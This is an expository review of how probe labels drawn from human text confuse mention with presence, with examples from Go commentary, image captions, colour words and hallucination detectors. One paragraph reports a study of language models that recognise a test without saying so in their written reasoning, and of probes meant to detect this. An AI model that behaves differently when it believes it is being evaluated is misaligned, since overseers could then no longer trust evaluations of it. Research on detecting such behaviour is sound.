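# Mention versus presence in concept labels taken from human text

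## How human text becomes a concept label for a probe

Probing is a common method in interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Researchers pick a concept, such as a threatened piece in a board game or a snake in a photograph, and train a small classifier to predict from the network's internal activity whether an input contains it. The classifier needs labeled examples, and researchers often take the labels from existing text about the inputs, such as comments on games, captions, tags or medical reports. These labels record whether a writer mentioned the concept, but a writer can leave out a concept that is present or mention one that is absent.

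In the board game Go, players place stones on the crossing points of a grid, and a stone stays on the board only while it, or the group it belongs to, touches at least one empty point. Suppose black stones occupy three sides of a lone white stone and the fourth side is empty. Black can capture the white stone by playing there next, a threat Go players call atari. Suppose also that a stronger player reviewing the game comments at this position only on a clumsy black shape on the other side of the board. A program that searches the comment for the word "atari" finds nothing and records 0, for absent. A program that counts the empty points around each group finds exactly one for the white stone and records 1, for present. The labels differ even though both programs work as designed. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, note that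 reviewers often don't mention atari because they and the players already know it is there.

### Probes, scores and kinds of label

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer transforms the previous layer's output into a new list of numbers, called its activations. The chess version of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, has twenty main layers, each of which produces 16,384 activations for every position (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*).

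A probe is a small classifier that predicts a concept label from such activations, usually those of a single layer. Most probes are linear. A linear probe computes σ(w·h + b), which means it multiplies each activation in h by a weight in w, adds up the products and a constant b, and uses the function σ to map the total to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b but leaves the network under study unchanged.

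To score a probe, researchers compare its predictions with the labels on examples held back from training. Accuracy is misleading when positives are rare, because a probe that always predicts "absent" would score well. Many studies therefore report AUC (the area under a curve that plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate), which equals the probability that the probe scores a random positive above a random negative. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect.

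Training a probe requires what *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls a labelling function, a procedure that gives each input its value for the concept. A mention label is positive when a text about the input names the concept, while a presence label is positive when the concept is true of the input, whether or not anyone wrote it down. People can assign presence labels by examining the input. For some concepts, a program can calculate them, and these are called state-computed labels. McGrath's group used only state-computed labels. They defined a concept as a function of the chess position, such as one that returns 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise.

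The accuracy of a label computed from the game state depends on the rule used to compute it. Tomlin and colleagues wrote a rule for the Go "eye", an empty area surrounded by one colour, but it misses eyes with dead enemy stones inside. McGrath and colleagues took subtler concepts, such as the value of threats, from the chess engine Stockfish, and they concede that the choice of engine is arbitrary. Atari in Go is easier to label because counting empty points requires no judgement.

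### What each step loses and adds

To produce a mention label, a person writes about the input and an extractor derives the label from that text. The person and the network may have different information. A Go reviewer goes through a whole game move by move, while one of the two networks in the Go study receives only the current stones, their counts of empty neighbours and a marker for a rule about repeated captures. A reviewer's comment can therefore refer to something outside that network's input.

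The reviewer then notices part of the position and overlooks or misreads the rest. The written comment leaves out still more, since nobody lists everything on a crowded board (the median comment in the Go collection is 14 words long). A comment can also mention things that aren't on the board. For example, a reviewer may name an atari that would have arisen from a different move, so the word "atari" appears in the comment even though no stone is in danger.

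Next, an extractor turns the text into data. The simplest extractor, a keyword search, misses paraphrases such as "White can lose that stone at once", which does not contain the word "atari". It also matches words used in the wrong sense. The Go keywords include "me" (an eye) and "up" (towards the centre of the board), which are both among the most common words in English. Captions have the same problem. In *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026) had to screen out "orange" as a colour, and compounds such as "hot dog" and "teddy bear", in which the object word does not refer to the object.

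A language model can use context and so avoids many of these errors. Hsu and colleagues had GPT-4o judge, from the caption alone, whether each object word was used to say that the object was in the image. It agreed with human annotators on 90.9% of a sample of 250 mentions. When it sorted the mentions that were not used this way into finer types, agreement ranged from 82.6% for hedges such as "possibly a remote control" to 98.9% for negations. This is accurate enough for many purposes. But a model that can correct misreadings of a comment still can't identify an atari that the reviewer never wrote about, because it has only the text.

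In the Go example, the error arises when the extractor's result becomes a binary label. A comment can assert a concept, deny it, raise it as a possibility or not mention it, but the label has only two values. A keyword search labels the first three cases 1 and the last 0, and the probe is trained to treat 0 as "absent". The reviewer made no claim about whether atari was present, so the 0 comes from the data format.

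Finally, researchers pair the labels with the activations of one layer and fit the probe. The probe can miss a concept that the layer holds in a form no linear probe can read. It can also rely on anything in the activations that correlates with the label. If reviewers mention atari mostly in sharp fights, signs of a sharp fight help predict the 1s. Each atari that reviewers don't mention becomes a negative training example, which lowers the probe's output for atari.

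The same process occurs when a language model writes the text. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies models that recognise a test without writing that they do. For six of the study's ten probes, a language-model judge marked where a model's written reasoning voiced this awareness, and the negatives were sentences of similar length and format from reasoning that never voiced it. Some of these negatives could come from a model that had recognised the test, which is the case the study is meant to investigate. The other four probes avoid this problem because they contrast evaluation prompts with deployment prompts, so their labels don't depend on whether the model mentions the test.

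### The two ways a label can be wrong

Crossing mention with presence gives four cases.

| | Concept present | Concept not present |
|---|---|---|
| **Text mentions it** | Correct positive | Spurious mention |
| **Text does not mention it** | Omission | Correct negative |

An omission, such as the reviewer's failure to mention the atari, puts a true case among the probe's negatives. Spurious mentions, which put false cases among the positives, can be mistakes or non-assertive mentions. A non-assertive mention names a thing without claiming that it is there, as in "no cars are visible".

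Hsu and colleagues make a related distinction for captions. They treat how a caption uses an object word and whether the object is in the image as independent properties, because the first depends only on the text and the second only on the image. Their data start from mentions and so don't cover the bottom row of the table, a problem for anyone who starts from text. Omissions are harder to find than spurious mentions because they leave no word to check, so finding one means going back to the input.

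### What researchers conclude from a score

Researchers usually conclude from a high score that the network encodes the concept. In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) explicitly treat a linear probe's ability to separate examples of a concept from unrelated examples as evidence that the model has learned the concept, and they use the probe's accuracy to measure how well. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They accept a high score as evidence that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it, and they warn against treating a low score as proof that the information is missing.

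Even a cautious interpretation of a probe's score depends on what the label means. With mention labels, a high score for "atari" shows that the activations help predict whether a reviewer will write the word. They might do so because they encode atari, or because they encode the kind of position in which reviewers mention it. A low score is just as hard to interpret, because a layer might separate atari from everything else perfectly while the reviewer's decision to mention it depends on something that isn't in the board position, such as the experience of the player who asked for the review.

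Researchers also compare probe scores across layers to find where a concept appears in the network. Konz and colleagues found that probes for snakes grew more accurate with depth, while probes for a visual pattern, the transition from fine detail to a smooth area, did best in the middle of the network. Mention labels can shift the layer where a probe does best. For example, a probe might be able to read every atari from an early layer, while a later layer combines atari with how much the stone is worth. If reviewers mention only the ataris that matter, a probe on the later layer will score higher, and a researcher who mistakes the mention labels for presence labels will place atari too deep in the network.

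Even when the labels are sound, the ranking of a model's layers can change with how the probes are scored. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict parts of speech from two layers of ELMo, an early language model. The first layer gave slightly higher accuracy, 97.2% against 96.6%. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, trained the same kind of probe to predict those tags, and subtracted its accuracy from the part-of-speech accuracy. On this measure, which they call selectivity, the second layer scored higher, with 31.4 points against 26.0.

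Researchers have scrutinized the labels less than the rest of the method. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a probe's performance as a function of the probe, the network, the network's training data and the probe's training data, and adds that the effect of the probe's training data has not been studied much. *On the Performance of Concept Probing* (de Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite, 2025) still describes the attention to that data as limited.

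### Why held-out data do not reveal the problem

Testing on fresh examples guards against a probe that has memorised its training set, but not against an error that the training and test labels share. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 held-out Go positions, an atari is present in 400, and reviewers mention atari in 100 of those 400 and nowhere else. A probe that detects atari perfectly will mark all 400, and 300 of its correct answers will count as false alarms. Its measured accuracy is 70%, and its AUC, with ties counted as half, is 0.83. A probe that always answers "absent" reaches 90% accuracy, and one that has learned which ataris reviewers mention reaches 100% and an AUC of 1. The same reviewing habits and keyword search produced both the training and test labels, so a probe scores higher by reproducing the reviewers' omissions.

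McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that testing a chess probe on held-out positions shows that whatever the probe has learned carries over to new positions, but can't show whether it has learned the concept or something that accompanies it.

An experiment on photographs suggests how well a probe can score by detecting a companion feature instead of the concept itself. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained an ordinary probe for a concept such as "horse" and collected horse-free images that it wrongly classified as horses. They then trained a second probe with those images as its positive examples, so its training images contained no horses. Across 148 concepts, the second probes averaged 74% accuracy on the held-out images, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The two kinds of probe also found similar directions, though this may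 be partly because they were trained against the same negatives. The experiment used presence labels, so a better probe could in principle have scored higher. With mention labels, the correct answer depends partly on the companion feature, here whatever prompts people to write, so a probe that ignored it would score lower.

Data from another source can expose a shared pattern if the pattern doesn't hold there. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for harmful requests scored 98.8–100% on data like their training set and 7.5–34.2% on two other collections of harmful requests. A second archive of Go reviews might not expose the pattern, because its reviewers probably leave out the same obvious things. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), on written reasoning that misrepresents how a model reached its answer, recommends the more direct check of comparing what the labels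 mean with the raw data instead of trusting the documentation. In that study, the artificial examples that probes classified most easily were the ones whose probes failed to transfer to cases that annotators had marked.

Control tasks, the randomly tagged tests that Hewitt and Liang introduced, check how well a probe can score by memorising arbitrary labels. Random-network baselines check how well it can score on an untrained network, and *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) reports that it can score surprisingly well. A probe that predicts mentions can pass both checks, because reviewers' habits are a real regularity that random labels lack and that a trained network may capture better than an untrained one. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model has already seen a benchmark, adds a control for cases where positives and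 negatives differ in other ways. It compares the probe with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets. For Go comments, this would show how well simple features of a position predict a mention, but both sides of the comparison would still use mention labels.

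## Why people leave out what is there

Omissions in human text follow patterns. A Go reviewer who skips one obvious atari will probably skip the next, and so will most other reviewers. Reporting bias is the systematic difference between how often things occur and how often people write about them. For a single concept, the relevant measure is the mention rate, the probability that a writer mentions the concept when it is present. This rate depends on what the writer sees, what the reader already knows, what the text is for and how much effort it takes to put the concept into words.

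### Five causes of omission

Sometimes the writer doesn't notice a thing or doesn't know what it is. Van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen (2017), in *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions*, compared Dutch, German and English descriptions of the same photographs. One shows the back of a street organ in a Dutch shopping street. All the Dutch writers and two of the Germans named it, while the English writers mentioned a yellow truck, a strange wooden trailer or an unusual vehicle. A search for "street organ" would label the photograph positive from the Dutch captions and negative from the English ones.

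People also leave out things that are too obvious to say. Westerbeek, Koolen and Maes (2015), in *Stored object knowledge and the production of referring expressions*, showed Dutch students sets of six objects and asked them to describe one so that a partner could pick it out. The target was always the only object of its kind, so "the tomato" was enough to identify it. Students still mentioned the colour more often the less typical it was, as with a yellow tomato. The colour was always visible, so the difference in how often they mentioned it came from what they already knew about tomatoes. The effect was weaker for objects with a distinctive shape, such as a lobster, which people can recognise without relying on colour.

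People also leave out things that are irrelevant to the purpose of the text. Captioners for COCO, a Microsoft collection of about 120,000 photographs with roughly five captions each, had instructions to describe the important parts of the scene and leave out unimportant details. A captioner who doesn't mention the light switch on the kitchen wall is doing the job properly, as is a radiologist who omits a finding with no clinical importance.

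Often a more specific word already covers the concept. A caption about a dancer doesn't need to add that the dancer is a person, but a search for "person" will miss it. An extractor can fix this if it knows which categories contain which. In *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions*, Berger and Ponti (2024) used WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings from general to specific, to count every "dancer" as a mention of a person too. This method can't recover a specific concept from a more general word. People tend to name things at a middle level of detail, which psychologists call the basic level. According to *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models* (2025), a common explanation is that words at this level carry the most useful information. If a caption says "chair", an extractor can infer that there is furniture in the room, but not whether the chair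 is an armchair.

Finally, some facts take effort to report. A captioner has to count to write "37 people" but not to write "a crowd". Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, observed that annotators count small groups and switch to "several" or "group of" as the number rises. Saying where things are can also be awkward, because "left" may mean the viewer's left or the left of somebody in the picture.

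The causes overlap. A captioner who wrote "a crowd" may have found counting tedious, thought nobody would care about the number, or both, and we can't tell which from the caption. But the causes need different remedies. A dictionary of categories can show that a "dancer" is a person, and asking for more detail may produce a number. Neither helps when the writer mistook a street organ for a truck.

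### Grice's maxims

The standard explanation for most of these omissions comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who treated conversation as cooperative. Speakers try to contribute what the exchange requires, and listeners interpret them on that assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* summarises the four maxims in which he spelled this out. Speakers should be as informative as required but no more so (quantity), relevant (relation), truthful (quality) and clear (manner).

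The rule against excess information explains the obvious omissions, since a reader who knows what ripe bananas look like learns nothing from "yellow". Relevance explains the omission of the light switch. Both parts of the quantity maxim apply to the dancer, because "dancer" tells the reader more than "person" and already implies it. The preference for "chair" over "armchair" suggests that speakers stop adding detail when it no longer serves their purpose.

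The theory doesn't cover things a writer failed to notice, because a writer can't decide to withhold what they haven't seen. Effort is a borderline case. Kamath and colleagues place it under quantity, arguing that "six cats" gives most readers hardly more information than "a group of cats" and takes the writer more effort. They apply the same reasoning to negation. Nobody mentions that a photograph of a dog and a cat has no parrots in it unless parrots have already come up.

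The maxims can also combine to exclude a detail. A captioner describing the same paper's example photograph of a boy throwing a ball could add that the ball will come down afterwards. If that is certain, it is too obvious to write, and if it isn't, the captioner lacks the evidence to write it.

People don't strictly follow the rule against excess information. *How Redundant Are Redundant Color Adjectives?* (2016) cites experiments in which speakers called a cup blue when "the cup" would have been enough, though they rarely called a banana yellow. It argues that the extra word can be efficient and therefore cooperative. That is plausible, but it loosens the meaning of "required", and a theory that can count any remark as required after the fact predicts little. Westerbeek's group avoided this problem by having forty other people rate, before the experiment began, how characteristic each colour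 was.

Grice's account also indicates when an omission is good evidence of absence. If a caption of a street scene doesn't mention a giraffe, there almost certainly wasn't one, because anybody would have mentioned it. The lack of any mention of a drainpipe, however, is almost no evidence that there wasn't one. A 0 in a set of mention labels is therefore reliable evidence of absence for some concepts and very weak evidence for others, although the 0s look the same in the data.

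### Counts from a trillion words

Gordon and Van Durme (2013) introduced the term reporting bias to research on language processing in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*. They worked on programs that extract general facts about the world from large amounts of text. Such programs tended to rely on the assumption that the more often people write something, the more likely it is to be true or typical. They checked this assumption against phrase counts that Google had compiled from about a trillion words of web text from around 2006.

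| Phrase | Count | Compared with | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| "his/her/my/your" eye(s) | 18,455,030 | the same with "spleen" | 47,216 |
| "murdered" | 2,843,529 | "breathed" | 725,034 |
| "inhaled" | 984,613 | "exhaled" | 168,985 |
| "was late" | 368,922 | "was on time" | 23,997 |
| "won the race" | 66,011 | "lost the race" | 10,430 |

Nearly everyone has a spleen, everyone who inhales also exhales, and most races have more losers than winners. The paper's comparison of accidents is starker. In 2006 the United States had about 4.3 million car crashes and 83 plane crashes, a count that included any event in which the plane was damaged. The web text mentioned car crashes or accidents 1.7 million times and plane crashes or accidents 604,000 times. Per crash, plane crashes were mentioned about 18,000 times as often as car crashes. This ratio is rough because the text covers more than one country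 and one year, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

Software that extracts facts from text can distort the counts again. KNEXT, an extraction system that Gordon and Van Durme used, extracted 31,168 statements that a person may be late and 14 that a person may be on time, a ratio of more than 2,000 to 1, compared with 15 to 1 in the web text. For murder and breathing, the distortion went the other way. KNEXT discarded any statement about murder that lacked a victim, and it produced more than twice as many statements about breathing as about murder. Its sources were a different collection of books, news and blogs, which may account for part of both changes. A researcher who switches extractors may change the bias of the labels without noticing.

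Gordon and Van Durme thought surprise was only part of the explanation, and proposed that people also report unsurprising things they value. In an account of a forest fire, we expect to hear about destroyed homes but not dead chipmunks. People leave out unusual facts if they are trivial, such as a scratch on somebody's left bicep. The bias also varies with genre. For example, a sports page over-reports matches compared with crimes. Some knowledge is hardly ever written down, such as the fact that an object can't be in two places at once.

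These counts compare kinds of things across a whole corpus. They show that frequency in text is a poor guide to frequency in the world, which was the paper's purpose. But they don't give a mention rate for any particular input, because nobody can check whether the people in the text had arrived on time. To measure that rate, researchers need text about something they can still examine, such as a photograph.

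### Which parts of a photograph people mention

Berg and colleagues (2012), in *Understanding and Predicting Importance in Images*, took what people choose to describe in a picture as a sign of what they find important. People describing the images were generally more likely to mention larger objects and those closer to the centre. They were also more likely to mention humans and animals than inanimate things.

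Berger and Ponti later measured the effect of object type in 31 languages. They used 3,600 photographs from many parts of the world, all of which had been described independently by writers in each language. Berger and Ponti examined every photograph themselves and marked which of 25 broad categories, such as animals, vehicles and jewellery, were visible in it. For each category, they calculated the share of captions that mentioned it, counting only photographs that contained it. This share, which they call salience, directly estimates the mention rate.

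| Category | Share of captions that mention it when it is visible |
|---|---|
| Animals | 69% |
| Food | 67% |
| People | 66% |
| Bags | 11% |
| Watches and clocks | 9% |
| Jewellery | 7% |

Even the categories at the top of this list go unmentioned in about a third of captions. Jewellery is at the bottom, and a researcher who used the captions as labels for it would miss 93% of the cases. The writers were not being careless, since their guidelines told them to imagine describing the picture to a visually impaired friend and to include all the main objects, and a necklace isn't a main object in most photographs.

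Part of the gap between categories may come from size and position, since a necklace is usually small and a person is often large and central. The figures therefore don't show that people find jewellery dull in itself. Separating these influences would require comparing objects of different types that take up the same area in the same part of the frame.

Mention rates also vary with the writer's language, especially for backgrounds such as sky, plants and mountains. Berger and Ponti compared English and Japanese captions of the COCO photographs and found that the Japanese writers mentioned clothing about twice as often as the English writers did, and pens and other writing implements about half as often. The instructions may explain some of this, since the Japanese project didn't tell its writers to skip unimportant details. But clothing also stood out in the 31-language collection, where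 all the writers had the same guidelines, although there were only two per language.

### What language models learned about colour

Colour became a popular test of how reporting bias affects systems that learn from text, because an object's typical colour is easy to establish and people often leave it out. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) report that "green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books. To find out how general the pattern was, they asked crowd workers how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of eleven colours. They then sorted the objects into those with one typical colour (carrots), those with a few (apples) and those that can be any colour (cars). In the books, writers attached a colour word to single-colour objects in 5.6% of mentions, compared with 20.3% for any-colour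 objects.

Paik's group then asked language models of the time, including GPT-2 and RoBERTa, to complete sentences such as "Most bananas are ...". The models' answers had a correlation of about 63 with the colour counts in the books and only 40 to 43 with the crowd workers' judgements, on a scale where 100 means perfect agreement. The answers therefore reflected what people write about the colours of objects more closely than how the objects look. The paper concluded that training on text alone naturally limits a model's understanding of language.

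*Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) revised that conclusion by testing much larger models on the same 521 objects. For objects with one typical colour, choosing the most frequent colour in the books gives the right answer 44% of the time, and none of the models in the earlier study did better. After seeing five worked examples, the largest version of GPT-3 reached 82% and Google's PaLM-540B reached 81%. With those examples, both also agreed more closely with the human judgements than with the book counts across all the objects. Without them, even these two models stayed closer to the book counts.

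A model may be able to learn that bananas are yellow even from text that repeatedly calls them green. Liu and colleagues note that their counts cover only colour words next to an object's name. A longer passage may state the typical colour outright, and a model may also learn that a word such as "most" indicates what is usual. Gordon and Van Durme had already pointed out that text can imply facts it doesn't state. Someone who writes "both my legs hurt" assumes that people have two legs, and someone who mentions a blue pencil implies that pencils are not always blue. A large model can pick up such implications from billions of sentences, whereas a keyword label discards them.

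Image captions also show reporting bias for colour. *Is BERT Blind?* (2023) found this in 2.3 billion image-caption pairs from LAION, a collection gathered from the web. Unbiased wording in captions therefore can't explain why models that also learn from images do better on colour.

More recent work suggests that verbal habits can influence a model's choice of words even when it perceives an object's colour correctly. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) asked people and vision-language models, which take in both images and text, to state a rule for when an object deserves a colour word, then checked whether they followed it. People's choices matched their rules about 80% of the time, whatever the object. The models accurately estimated how much of each object had the colour, but they broke their own rules most often for objects strongly associated with a colour. The study attributes this to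 linguistic priors, meaning expectations that come from language. If that is right, a model's internal activity may represent the true colour while its words follow what people usually write, which is one reason to use a probe to look inside a model.

### Captions under different instructions

Kamath and colleagues studied four kinds of language that Grice's maxims predict will be scarce in captions: spatial relations, counts, negation and temporal relations. They searched four datasets for spatial terms ("on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of"), the numbers from two to ten, negations ("not" and "n't") and temporal terms ("before" and "after"). The datasets were LAION, which consists of the descriptions that website owners attach to their images; COCO, whose captions come from paid annotators; and the training data of LLaVA-1.5 and of Molmo, two vision-language models with open data.

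Some keyword matches are false, such as "under" in "jeans under $25". The researchers therefore read 100 matches for each kind of language in each collection, checked whether the text expressed the relation and the image showed it, and scaled down the keyword rates accordingly. In the table, the number before each slash is the percentage of texts with a keyword, and the number after it is the estimated percentage that meet both conditions.

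| Kind of language | LAION | COCO | LLaVA-1.5 training data | Molmo training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 0.3 / 0.1 | 3.7 / 3.7 | 5.8 / 4.7 | 3.3 / 2.2 |
| Counts | 8.8 / 1.7 | 10.8 / 10.4 | 12.4 / 6.0 | 28.8 / 16.8 |
| Negation | 0.8 / 0.1 | 0.2 / 0.1 | 5.2 / 1.4 | 6.0 / 3.2 |
| Temporal relations | 0.9 / 0.2 | 0.2 / 0.1 | 1.7 / 0.6 | 2.9 / 0.3 |

For comparison, the word "black" occurs in 3.2% of LAION captions, over thirty times the true rate for all the spatial phrases combined. The table also shows how much the reliability of a keyword search depends on the source. Number words in COCO captions are nearly always real counts of something in the picture, while about four out of five number words in LAION captions are not.

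The true rates may be somewhat higher than those in the table, because the search misses some cases. Its negation keywords don't match "there are no parrots", and the researchers left out "on" because it so rarely describes a position (in "on sale", for example, it doesn't). More fundamentally, low rates in text don't prove that people left things out, because the images may have contained little to report. In the case of counting, Kamath and colleagues noticed that few of the photographs in their experiment contained more than two of any one object.

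To deal with this difficulty, the researchers kept the images fixed. They drew 100 photographs at random from COCO and collected new captions for them under four sets of instructions. One set was COCO's own. Two others came from LLaVA-1.5 and from PixMo, the caption collection made for Molmo, and both ask for the number of objects and their positions. The researchers wrote the fourth set, which asked for all four kinds of language. Captions had to have at least eight words, with no upper limit. The researchers then checked by hand how many of the 100 captions written under each set of instructions contained each kind of language.

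| Captions (of 100) that contain | COCO's instructions | LLaVA-1.5's | PixMo's | The researchers' own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| Counts | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |
| Negation | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
| Temporal relations | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

Under the researchers' own instructions, captions with negation rose from 2 to 52 and captions with temporal language from 2 to 44. This is causal evidence, which the corpus counts could not provide. Every group of writers saw the same photographs, so the change must come from the instructions or the writers, and a chance difference between groups could hardly produce a jump from 2 to 52. The result also rules out the idea that such things are too hard to put into words, since people wrote them down when asked.

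With 100 captions per condition, small differences such as the rise in spatial language from 8 to 14 could be due to chance. Some of the rise in temporal language from 2 to 44 may come from removing COCO's instruction not to describe what might have happened in the past or future. The captions written under the LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo instructions are therefore a useful second baseline, and they contained temporal language in 0 and 1 cases respectively. What counts as present is also less clear for time than for the other three, because a writer can see two cats in a photograph but has to infer the moment after a throw.

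Requiring longer captions makes people mention some of these things more often, but not all of them. Kamath and colleagues collected captions for 50 of the photographs under COCO's instructions, but with a minimum of 50 words. Spatial language appeared in 10 of the 50 and counts in 25, about double the earlier rates, while negation and temporal language appeared in none. The temporal result is again ambiguous because COCO's ban still applied, but nothing in the instructions forbade negation. A higher word count makes people say more of what they were already inclined to say, so it helps where brevity was the obstacle. It gives them no reason to mention that a photograph contains no parrots, but an instruction does, because it changes what is relevant.

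Captions written by a language model show the same gaps. GPT-4 produced a large part of the LLaVA-1.5 training data, under instructions to include counts and relative positions. Negation and temporal language, which the instructions didn't cover, remained rare, with true rates of 1.4% and 0.6%. Kamath and colleagues give two reasons: language models learn from text in which people left these things out, and, like human annotators, they respond to what they are instructed to include. The data also contained many false statements, such as "left of" for something on the right, and the hand check cut the counting rate by half, to below COCO's. GPT-4 is an old model, so these errors are weak evidence of how well current models count or locate objects. Better perception alone would not remove the omissions, because a model that counts perfectly can still write "a group of cats" if it isn't prompted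 for the number.

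## When text names something that is not there

The caption "A man without a shirt playing tennis" contains the word "shirt", so a keyword search for shirts labels the photograph as showing one. Van Miltenburg, Morante and Elliott (2016), in *Pragmatic factors in image description*, searched two collections of human captions for words such as "no", "not" and "without". Such words appeared in 0.56% of the captions in Flickr30K, a set of about 30,000 photographs, and in 0.54% of those in COCO. Kamath and colleagues reported a lower rate for COCO, 0.2%, but searched only for "not" and "n't".

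Naming something absent is a much rarer error than omission, affecting one caption in 180, but it falls mostly on a few concepts. About a third of the negations in Flickr30K say that somebody has no shirt on, so a probe for shirts gets disproportionately many false positives. The error also varies by genre. Go reviewers discuss moves nobody played, and radiologists list the diseases they have ruled out.

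### Six kinds of non-assertive mention

Negation is only one kind of non-assertive mention.

| Kind | Example | What it tells us about the named object |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "no cars are visible" | There is no car in view |
| Hedge | "possibly a remote control" | There may be a remote control |
| Purpose | "a bench for people to sit on" | Nothing about whether people are there |
| Depiction | "a painting of a ship" | There is a picture of a ship |
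| Hypothetical | "large enough to fit a truck" | Nothing about whether a truck is there |
| Quotation | a sign that says "no dogs" | The word is there |

A keyword search records a 1 in all six cases. Sometimes the 1 is correct by luck, since people may well be sitting on the bench. A non-assertive mention produces a false positive only when the object is absent.

Philosophers use "mention" more narrowly, for the last row of the table. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) gives the standard example, in which "Bananas have a peel" uses the word and a remark that "Bananas" has seven letters only mentions it. Software that misses this difference can flag a post as hateful because it quotes a hateful statement to answer it. A mention label, as defined here, is positive whether the text uses the word or only mentions it.

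Discarding any object word that follows "no", "not" or "without" works for the caption about the shirtless tennis player but fails on other captions from Flickr30K. One describes three teenagers, "two without shoes", which implies that the third is wearing shoes. Another describes a man in a penguin suit running with a man who isn't in one, so the picture contains a penguin suit even though the caption also negates it. Some negations aren't about what the picture shows, as with a tattoo that reads "no regrets".

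### NAME-Bench

Hsu and colleagues built NAME-Bench, the largest test of this problem for captions. It contains 25,497 object mentions from captions that five vision-language models wrote for COCO photographs. The models were LLaVA-1.5 and four newer ones: two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and LLaVA-OneVision-2. The researchers found mentions of 80 kinds of object by keyword search, then labelled them by combining GPT-4o's judgement of how each caption used the word with COCO's annotations of which objects were in the photograph. A mention is concrete if the caption asserts that the object is present and it is, hallucinated if the caption asserts this but the object is absent, and non-assertive if the caption doesn't assert it, whatever the photograph shows.

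The benchmark divides non-assertive mentions into hedges, depictions, purposes and negations. It counts text on signs as depictions, and it leaves out general statements such as "a road where cars usually drive".

Two people checked a sample of GPT-4o's labels. They agreed with each other on 91.8% of mentions for the three main classes (Cohen's kappa 0.79) and 92.4% for the finer category (kappa 0.90), where a kappa of 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o agreed with them 90.9% of the time on the main classes, about as often as they agreed with each other. The presence labels have a separate weakness, because COCO's annotators missed some objects, and a correct claim about one of those counts as a hallucination.

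When captioning randomly chosen photographs, LLaVA-1.5 used 1.3% of its object words non-assertively, compared with 4.2–5.0% for the newer models. The newer models hallucinated in 5.7–8.9% of their assertions, compared with 28.2% for LLaVA-1.5. Non-assertive mentions therefore account for a larger share of the newer models' apparent errors, which makes them a bigger problem for anyone measuring hallucination.

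Hsu and colleagues measured the effect on two standard metrics. CHAIR searches a caption for object words and counts an object as hallucinated if neither the annotations nor the human captions of that image include it. THRONE instead uses a language model to determine whether the caption implies that the object is in the image. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the five captioning models.

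| Kind of mention | Counted as hallucinated by CHAIR | Counted as hallucinated by THRONE |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 49–59% | 55–62% |
| Depiction | 36–52% | 58–66% |
| Purpose | 34–38% | 29–62% |
| Negation | 30–68% | 0–14% |
| All four | 46–54% | 48–55% |

Most of the mentions that CHAIR didn't count were of objects in the picture. On the four newer models, non-assertive mentions made up 28–37% of what CHAIR counted as hallucinated, compared with about 2% on LLaVA-1.5.

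THRONE handles negation well but does no better overall. Its language models are small, so Hsu and colleagues substituted a stronger one, Llama-3.1-8B, and asked it the same questions. The stronger model still counted 41% of the newer models' non-assertive mentions as hallucinated, including half of the hedges. The wording of the question probably matters as well as the model. A caption about a painting of a ship loosely implies a ship, so a researcher who wants presence labels has to ask whether the caption claims that a real ship is there.

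### What the probes flagged

Hsu and colleagues also tested twelve hallucination detectors, which score how likely each object mention is to be hallucinated. Some of them are probes trained on the captioning model's internal activity, with hallucinated mentions as positives and concrete mentions as negatives. Unlike concept probes, they are meant to detect claims about absent objects rather than the objects themselves. But their training data, like many concept datasets, have no examples in which the text names an object without claiming it is present.

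The researchers set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 10% of concrete mentions. At that threshold, the trained probes flagged 56% of non-assertive mentions and about 59% of real hallucinations, averaged over the same probes and models. A correct detector would flag no non-assertive mentions. The probes could distinguish ordinary correct mentions from the other two kinds, but they barely distinguished false claims from mentions that made no claim.

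Detectors that need no training flagged 31% on average, and their errors followed a different pattern. One of them, SVAR, sums the model's attention to the image as the model generates the object word. It flagged 97–100% of negations but 4–22% of depictions. This makes sense because a painted ship is visible in the image, so the model can attend to it as it could not to a missing car.

The researchers ran each finished caption through the language-model part of the captioning system, without the image, and trained a probe on the resulting activations. The probe still separated hallucinated from concrete mentions with an AUC of 0.81–0.88. Part of this performance came from position, since hallucinations tend to occur late in a caption. When the researchers compared only mentions at matching positions, the AUC fell to 0.65 for LLaVA-1.5 but stayed at 0.77–0.86 for the newer models. On the same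 comparison, a probe that used activations computed with the image present scored 0.76 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.83–0.89 for the newer models.

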